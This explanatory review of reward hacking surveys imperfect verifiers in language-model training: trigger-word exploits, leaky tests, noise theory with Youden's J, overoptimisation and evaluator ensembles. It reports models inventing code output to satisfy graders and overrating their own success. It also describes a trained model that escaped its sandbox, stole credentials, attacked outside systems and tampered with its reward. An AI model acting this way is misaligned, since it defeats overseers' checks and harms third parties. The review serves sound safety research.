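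Suppose a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4, a failure −1, and stopping after Python 0. The installation succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When the log shows only that Python is installed, a sceptical rater thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that NumPy is there too, and an optimistic rater thinks 70 per cent:

| What the agent does | True value | Sceptical rater's score | Optimistic rater's score |
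|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Installs NumPy verbosely | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The quiet installation is the best choice, but neither rater scores it highest. Training with the optimistic rater produces an agent that doesn't attempt the installation and is rewarded because the rater assumes the installation succeeded. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Formally, the agent's policy makes the rater overestimate its results more than a reference policy does, and it scores at least as well as the reference policy. With the sceptical rater, the agent gives up 0.8 points of real value to prove that it did the work. This is called overjustification. The rater underestimates the agent less than before, but the true value falls.

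Lang and colleagues prove a result for settings where the same events always produce the same log. If the policy with the best scores is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the policy that is.

In the NumPy example, a learning system could recover the true values from the same comparisons if it were given information about what the rater could see and believed. This does not always work. In another example, the rater cannot tell an ordinary success from one in which the agent first suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can tell their values apart.

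The theorem concerns an idealised rater, and Lang and colleagues ran no experiment with people. Overstated success seems to be common in practice. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce found high rates of it in transcripts of real coding sessions, although this does not show that raters' partial views caused it.

### When training exploits an error

To find out what false positives do to training, Egashira and colleagues put errors into a correct verifier deliberately, usually one kind at a time. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the right answer was never in doubt. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and then tested them on 500 new sums. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct:

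| Verifier during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
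| Rejects right answers that lack that mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points. Random errors don't consistently reward any particular habit, and right answers still earn more on average. When the verifier accepted any response containing "python", Qwen ended up far worse than before training.

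Models that learned the trigger word "Certainly" mostly put it at the start and then did the sum correctly, but models that learned "python" wrote code and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the model gave −33.054. The verifier rewarded the whole response, so training reinforced the made-up output along with the trigger word.

Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage, but it stopped progress. Once nearly every response contains the trigger, the responses in a group all earn the same reward, so there is no learning signal. Rewarding approximate answers had the same effect, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. The "Certainly" version of Qwen still had much of its ability. Given 16 attempts at each sum, it solved 90.0 per cent, compared with 91.0 per cent for the model trained without errors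 and 4.0 per cent for the "python" version.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain a trigger and average the advantages that a correct verifier would have given them. A positive result means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They then trained OLMo with dozens of different three-word triggers, including these four:

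| Trigger | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about equally unhelpful but less common, and the model never exploited it. Training instead made correct answers without the phrase more common, which earned just as much reward. Another model, already trained to follow instructions, never produced the word "python", so it learned as if the verifier had no errors. A trigger that worked only half the time also went unexploited.

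The verifier's error rate at the start of training was therefore a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward pushed every estimate in the same direction.

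False negatives alone never caused a collapse. But OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random, and the gap remained at the end of the run, so "delay" may understate the effect. When the verifier rejected everything in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Combining this rule with the "Certainly" trigger only delayed Qwen, because it no longer wrote the English word, but OLMo collapsed completely.

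Using a correct verifier once every ten steps was enough to rescue most of the runs that had stopped improving. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate and needed a correct verifier every second step to prevent it. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but also reasoned correctly. The faulty verifier then gave every response the same reward, so the policy learned only from the correct verifier.

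These results all come from one simple task with artificial errors, though the pattern also held for a 32-billion-parameter model and two other training algorithms.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, using five random seeds for each. Zhang had preregistered the main analyses, committing to them publicly before the data existed.

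The original tests often rewarded wrong programs, and this raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new exercises, the model trained with those tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other model. The upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest difference to disregard.

This is partly because some of the apparent errors may not have been errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and could confirm that about 48 per cent were wrong. More than 1,300 wrong programs were therefore rewarded, but the model did not learn to exploit those rewards. Wrong programs earned about the same share of the reward in the first training steps as in the last, and that share did not grow when training was continued to twice the length. The model had already been writing the same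 wrong programs before training.

The results probably differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because of how widely each error applies. "Certainly" earned reward on every sum, so each success strengthened the same habit. In MBPP, a wrong program passes because the tests for that exercise miss its particular bug. The largest group of such errors that Zhang examined contained 55 programs, all different, and none looked like a deliberate trick. They shared no trigger, so the policy could learn little from one exercise that applied to the next.

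This interpretation goes somewhat beyond what Zhang tested, and the result covers only small models, short exercises and a few hundred steps. A more capable model might find a trick that works across many tasks, such as looking up the published solution. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a coding-tool company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another software benchmark. Cursor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

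Zhang also found that predicting where rewards will go wrong takes little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts closely predicted which exercises would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80), but not how much harm the errors would do.

### Lessons that carry over to other tasks

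Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers would not endorse. A model that does this in training may also learn to misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to hack rewards made a model much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

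In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment. Its researchers trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were hackable. They wanted to approximate a real training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

The model learned to hack, then misbehaved in simulations unrelated to the training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give dangerous advice about biological weapons when a grader seemed to want it. While doing these things, it often wrote in its reasoning about satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

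The model appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader and no bad behaviour that would earn a high score. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the task at hand. This pattern makes the model's misbehaviour hard to detect, because ordinary tests of conduct often don't reward it.

The comparison with the model's earlier version makes training on hackable tasks a plausible cause. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose environments they knew were vulnerable. They tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to real incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside systems.

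What a model learns from a false positive may also depend on whether the behaviour counts as cheating. Rogero describes inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but this leads to less misconduct of other kinds, for reasons that researchers do not understand well. Zhang suggests that honest mistakes that happen to pass weak tests may lack the cheating that drives this wider misconduct, though the MBPP experiment did not test this.

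### How often current models do it

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes a tracker that records how often AI agents cheat when a task gives them the chance. In its December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent).

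Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1 per cent, the chance would be 98 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 earlier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that scores the work. Cheating rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent, and some models that did not cheat on the standard tasks did so on harder versions. On an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, the evaluation organisation METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to hack the reward in about 80 per cent of attempts.

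Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models were an exception in the other. A third study, of long coding tasks, found less reward hacking in the more capable models.

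## When optimising an imperfect reward does harm

A reward with errors is only sometimes safe to optimise. Tests that let some errors through trained Zhang's model about as well as thorough ones, but a single trigger word destroyed another model's ability to do arithmetic. A reward passes the strictest test of safety only if a higher score can never go with a worse result.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper also published under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, turn this test into a definition. Write R(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and R*(π) for the total intended reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π₁ and π₂ with

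R(π₁) < R(π₂) and R*(π₁) > R*(π₂)

Switching from π₁ to π₂ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, which measures what the designers want. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The designers value each room equally, so the intended reward is [1, 1, 1]. One proxy, [1, 1, 0], leaves out the kitchen, and another, [1, 0, 0], counts only the attic:

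| Rooms cleaned | Intended [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe because the robot can earn another point only by cleaning one more of the two rooms that count, and in exchange it gives up at most the kitchen, which is worth the same. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning the other two rooms.

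A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms' true values are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, even [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic every day and earns 1 from both rewards. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten, earning 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the intended reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the second earns almost twice as much of the intended reward.

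This illustrates the theorem of Skalse and colleagues mentioned earlier, that over all randomised policies, hacking is ruled out only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank the policies identically. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward ranks policies by how far these frequencies lie in a particular direction. Unless the two rewards' directions coincide, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. A finite list of policies may not include one with the changed frequencies, but there is always such a randomised policy, because a slight change in the action probabilities produces it.

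The result still holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones. Unlike the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, it doesn't assume that attributes compete for a shared resource.

The definition is conservative, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to reach either one. The definition also counts excellent policies that the proxy scores badly, and most of those do no harm because training would never find them. The exception is a simple good behaviour that appears early, makes the proxy look trustworthy, and disappears as training continues. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.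 Since nearly every proxy is hackable by this definition, it is more useful to ask how much harm a given error does under a given amount of optimisation.

### Random errors and the factor J

Random errors are the easiest to analyse. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is valuable, and not on its wording, its format or the question. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive what such errors do to a yes-or-no reward. If r* is 1 for a valuable response and 0 for a worthless one, the expected reward is

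E[reward | r*] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) r*

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which cancels the constant ρ+. What remains is the intended reward multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that rewards right and wrong responses equally often.

J explains why training can succeed even when most rewards go to wrong responses. The verifier in the earlier example, with ρ− = 0.10 and ρ+ = 0.05, has a J of 0.85. The mean reward across all responses is 0.067. Right responses earn 0.833 more than this on average, and wrong ones earn 0.017 less. Wrong responses as a whole therefore become less probable, even though most of the rewarded responses are wrong.

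Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the course of training. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups and small steps,

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

In this simplified two-outcome form, everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction:

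- If J > 0, wrong answers become rarer until almost none are left. Errors slow this down, so that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, but they don't change where it ends.
- If J = 0, the reward carries no information and the policy drifts.
- If J < 0, wrong answers take over.

The equation also says that a policy which never answers correctly (p = 1) cannot improve, however good the verifier is.

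Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python. They started from unit tests, which they treated as correct, and flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. The table gives the share of new problems solved at the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent.

| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Problems solved |
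|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

As predicted, the effect of training changed direction at zero. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. It is unclear from these runs whether a model trained on a noisy reward eventually reaches the same level as one trained on a clean reward, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

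The evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives is a 1.4-point gap between the two rows with J = 0.3, a single pair of settings. Rad and colleagues connect this gap to their formulas for late training, but those formulas suggest the opposite, because the error eventually shrinks like 1/t² without false negatives and only like 1/t with them.

The equation does explain the gap at the start of training. When a model gets most answers wrong, a verifier with only false negatives gives very few rewards. The standard deviation σ is then small, and dividing by it gives each reward more weight. At the model's starting level, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning should be more than twice as fast in the first case. The two speeds are equal when half the answers are right, and beyond that point learning is slower with false negatives.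 Egashira and colleagues also found mixed results. At equal J, random false positives did more damage to Qwen, while random false negatives did more to OLMo. It is therefore reasonable to expect false positives to do more harm on hard problems, but not on all problems.

Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes the prediction. The policy settles where the pull of the penalty balances the push of the reward, and that point depends on J. A noisier reward pushes less, so the policy settles at a lower level and further training doesn't help.

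J is an average, so it can hide systematic errors. Zhang's leaky tests had a J well above zero, so wrong programs should have disappeared, but they became rarer in only one of the three families Zhang tested. This is probably because a wrong program that passes the tests once passes them every time. It earns exactly as much reward as a right one, so training does not favour the right one.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

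Many evaluators give a score on a scale rather than a yes or no. The simplest way to optimise such a score is to generate K candidates and keep the highest-scoring one.

Suppose each candidate's score is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The average error is zero across all candidates but positive for the highest-scoring one, which is usually both good and overrated because quality and error both raise the score. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of 3.55, of which only 1.77 is quality. A perfect evaluator would have chosen a candidate with an expected quality of 2.51.

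For the general formula, let m_K be the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution (m_100 is 2.51). Let σ_Q and σ_E be the standard deviations of quality and error. Then

expected score of the winner = m_K √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

expected quality of the winner = m_K σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

The first line holds because the score is normal, with variance σ_Q² + σ_E². The second follows because, on average, a share σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²) of any score is quality. A perfect evaluator would give a gain of m_K σ_Q, so the imperfect one achieves a fraction σ_Q/√(σ_Q² + σ_E²) of the possible gain. This fraction, 0.71 in the example, is also the correlation between score and quality. Averaging the scores of several evaluators raises this fraction by reducing σ_E, to the extent that their errors differ.

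With normal errors, the fraction is the same for every K. As K grows, the winner becomes more overrated, but its quality also keeps rising, so selecting harder never does harm.

Heavy-tailed errors are worse. An error is heavy-tailed if very large values, though rare, are much more common than a normal distribution would allow. A winner with a score of 6 might combine a quality of 3 with an error of 3, or an ordinary quality of 0 with an error of 6. If quality and error are both normal, the first explanation is about 8,000 times as likely, because two fairly rare events are far more probable than one extremely rare one. If instead the probability density of large errors falls only with the cube of their size, an error of 6 is just eight times rarer than an error of 3, while a quality of 3 is still 90 times rarer than a quality of 0. The second explanation is then about 11 times as likely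 as the first. With such errors, as K grows, the winner's score keeps rising while its expected quality falls back towards the average of all candidates.

An evaluator with a bug can produce a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator is exactly right except that 1 per cent of candidates, good and bad alike, happen to trigger a bug that adds 10 points. The variance of this error is almost exactly 1, the same as in the normal example, but the results are very different:

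| Candidates (K) | Quality with a perfect evaluator | Quality with normal errors | Quality with the rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.50 |

With ten candidates, the buggy evaluator is the better of the two imperfect ones because the bug rarely appears. With 100, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one candidate triggers the bug and wins whatever its quality. Quality recovers at 1,000 only because the bonus has a fixed size, so when several candidates trigger the bug, the best of them wins. If triggering the bug also made the work worse, as writing "python" did in the arithmetic experiments, the recovery would be smaller or absent.

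An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it will be under heavy selection. That depends on how accurate it is on the few outputs it scores highest.

### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the intended reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) provides the classic measurements. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised a language model against each of these proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

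The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

best of n candidates: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave higher gold scores.

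The selection formula above helps explain the first curve. Choosing the best of n gives d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, and with independent normal errors the chosen output's quality is almost exactly proportional to d. The ratio of quality to d stays between 0.92 and 0.95 for n between 10 and 10,000. Independent normal errors therefore produce the αd term but no decline, so the −βd² term must come from other kinds of error, either heavy-tailed or more common in the outputs that optimisation favours.

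Later work has found the same divergence with other evaluators, but often without the smooth curve. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained a model to program, using a small language model to judge whether its code would pass the tests. The judge's scores kept rising, but the score on real tests peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652 by the end. With a larger judge, the final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached by training with real tests. Each judge was used in only one training run.

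Gupta and Joshi collect more cases. When one group rewarded whole answers using a model that grades individual reasoning steps, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71 to 31 per cent. In another study, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. A smooth curve fitted to the average of those ten runs would not describe any of them. Drift can also happen without collapse. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not actually met grew from 39 to 65 per cent under a weak judge. There was no such trend under a strong judge.

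The gold standard is a weak point in all these experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the gold judge, and won 89.6 per cent of comparisons in creative writing. The gold scores in such a run would show no decline.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

Researchers disagree about how much reward error a model can tolerate in training. Plesner and colleagues gave the optimistic answer in their title. They trained Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on short Python exercises. Each time an exercise came up, there was a set probability that they would invert every test result for the whole group of 16 responses. The table gives the average share of tests the model passed late in training, on 90 exercises kept out of training. The model scored 0.487 before training.

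| Groups inverted | J | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

The loss was under one point up to 20 per cent, although the confidence interval at 20 per cent ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The four runs differed greatly at 50 per cent.

This kind of error does unusually little harm. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it but leaves the sizes unchanged, so on average the signal is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, where p here is the share of groups inverted. Errors that affect responses one at a time scramble the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10 per cent of individual responses instead, the final score was 0.863, and when they flipped 10 per cent of individual test results it was 0.852, compared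 with 0.883 for whole groups. J is 0.8 in all three cases. Each of the two lower scores comes from only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Zhu and Kang (2026) give the pessimistic answer in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from a completely wrong answer key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang checked the key, which consisted of a model's own supposedly wrong answers, and found that at least 16 per cent of them were right. These had been marked wrong because the original reference listed only one of several valid answers or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form.

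They removed those and trained the same kind of model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the remaining 12,769 problems. A model trained with a wrong answer key scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained with a correct key, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. This model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When the key mixed right and wrong answers, the average drop grew steadily, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent wrong to 9.8 at 100 per cent.

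Naturally occurring mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi suggest that the two sides reached different conclusions because they studied different errors. In their view, random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stop learning or ruin the model. Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues directly support this. Accepting a random half of all wrong answers did far less harm than accepting wrong answers that contained the word "python".

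The claim about random errors needs qualifying. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40 per cent of questions flipped, compared with 76 per cent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, although J is then 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. In a different study, independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, either of which can turn a delay into a permanent loss. It also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

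Results from Qwen's mathematical models are poor evidence that training tolerates faulty rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still dispute the reason, but Qwen may have seen the benchmark during training, since it could reproduce the rest of more than half the problems when given the first 60 per cent of each.

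Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys fit neither half of the reconciliation. The errors are not random, because each question always has the same wrong answer, and no single trick exploits them all, because the wrong answer to one question earns no reward on the next. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right response, so ρ− is 1 and J equals −ρ+. J is therefore negative for that question if the policy ever produces the wrong answer in the key, even if the average J over all questions is well above zero. The policy in this experiment often produced those answers, because they came from a model of the same kind, and its average reward was 149 per cent higher than with the correct key.

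J does not predict the outcome here either. When every key was wrong, J was never above zero, but the trained model still did better than the untrained one on single attempts. Given several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1 per cent fewer problems than the untrained model. It had presumably learned something general, such as how to present an answer, along with many unrelated mistakes. A key of random whole numbers did more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Almost no response matches a random number, so J is barely below zero and the equation predicts hardly any change. Part of the explanation may be that GRPO gives a lone accepted response in a group of 16 an advantage of about +3.9, so each accidental match pushes the policy hard in an arbitrary direction.

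Attempts to correct for errors also test this distinction. Cai and colleagues show that if ρ+ and ρ− are known and the errors are random, replacing each reward with (reward − ρ+)/J makes it correct on average. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this change, so they apply the correction afterwards. They also give a version that needs only ρ−. In their experiments with artificial random errors, both versions brought training close to the results with clean rewards. Zhu and Kang tried the second version on an answer key that was half wrong. It did no better than ordinary GRPO and finished more than 3 points behind training on a correct key. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed even with the true error rates. The correction uses only how often the key is wrong and doesn't account for which questions it gets wrong.

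## Combining several judgements of the same quality

An evaluator's error rate doesn't show which of its verdicts are wrong. A second evaluator that makes different mistakes gives some evidence of which ones are, because when their yes-or-no verdicts on the same question differ, one must be wrong.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists ten possible defences against reward hacking, one of which is to use several rewards together, because they may be harder to hack than one. The rewards could be different physical implementations of the same formula, or different proxies for the same informal aim. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might close its eyes. A separate camera on the ceiling would still record the mess. The proposal is a single short paragraph. It mentions averaging the rewards, taking the minimum and taking quantiles without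 choosing between them, and warns that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards at once.

The rules below are for evaluators that all try to measure the same quality. Combining measures of different qualities creates other problems. For example, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating a main reward and a secondary one alike can favour whichever is easier to earn.

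### Rules for yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose n evaluators each accept or reject a response, with the same error rates and independent mistakes. If the designers reward a response only when all n accept it, the combined error rates are

false positives: (ρ+)ⁿ

false negatives: 1 − (1 − ρ−)ⁿ

If one acceptance is enough, they are

false positives: 1 − (1 − ρ+)ⁿ

false negatives: (ρ−)ⁿ

Suppose each evaluator accepts a worthless response with probability ρ+ = 10% and rejects a valuable one with probability ρ− = 20%, and their errors are independent. If a response is rewarded only when two evaluators both accept it, a worthless response is rewarded with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A valuable one is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so 36% of valuable responses get no reward. If the reward instead depends on a majority of three evaluators, a worthless response is rewarded with probability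 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The last two columns of the table show the speed of learning relative to a single evaluator, first when 2% of the policy's responses are right and then when half are. Both columns use Rad and colleagues' equation, in which the speed of learning is proportional to J/σ.

| Rule | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Speed, 2% right | Speed, 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
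| Both of two | 1% | 36% | 0.63 | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| Either of two | 19% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 0.87 | 1.9 | 1.24 |

With two evaluators, requiring both to approve removes 9 points of false positives but adds 16 points of false negatives, so J falls. Requiring only one to approve removes 16 points of false negatives and adds 9 points of false positives, so J rises. If each evaluator's two error rates were swapped, requiring both would give the higher J. Taking the majority of three reduces both errors, but it needs a third evaluator whose mistakes are independent of the others'.

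On hard problems, requiring both verdicts works better than accepting either, even though accepting either has the higher J. When 2% of responses are correct, 57% of the rewards under the "both" rule go to correct responses, compared with 9% under the "either" rule. The "both" rule also gives far fewer rewards, so GRPO gives each one more weight, and learning is about twice as fast. Once the policy gets half its answers right, accepting either is faster. A designer could therefore start by requiring both verdicts and later accept either, at least if the errors are random.

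The case for the stricter "both" rule is stronger when the policy can learn to trigger the evaluators' errors. A trick that fools one evaluator earns full reward under the "either" rule, but under the "both" rule it earns nothing unless the same response also fools the other evaluator. If 5% of the policy's responses happen to contain a phrase that fools one evaluator and 5% contain a phrase that fools the other, only about 0.25% contain both, so training has far fewer chances to reinforce the combination.

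Designers can also average the verdicts, giving half a point when only one of two evaluators accepts a response. Valuable responses still earn 0.8 on average and worthless ones 0.1, as with one evaluator, but individual rewards vary less. However, the policy earns half credit for fooling just one evaluator, so it can learn to fool them one at a time.

### Rules for scores

When evaluators give scores on a scale, the minimum corresponds to requiring all to approve, the maximum to accepting if any approves, and the median to a majority vote. Designers can also take the mean, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from it:

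combined score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is that of the evaluators' scores for one response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows how four rules rank three invented answers, each scored by five evaluators, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Worst score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worthless, but fools one evaluator | 0, 0, 0, 0, 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
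| Excellent but unusual | 7, 6, 5, 2, 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |

The mean ranks the worthless answer above the ordinary one because a single large error raises its average. The worst score and the penalty prevent this, but they also rank the excellent answer below the ordinary one. The median ranks all three correctly here, though it would fail if three of the five evaluators made the same mistake.

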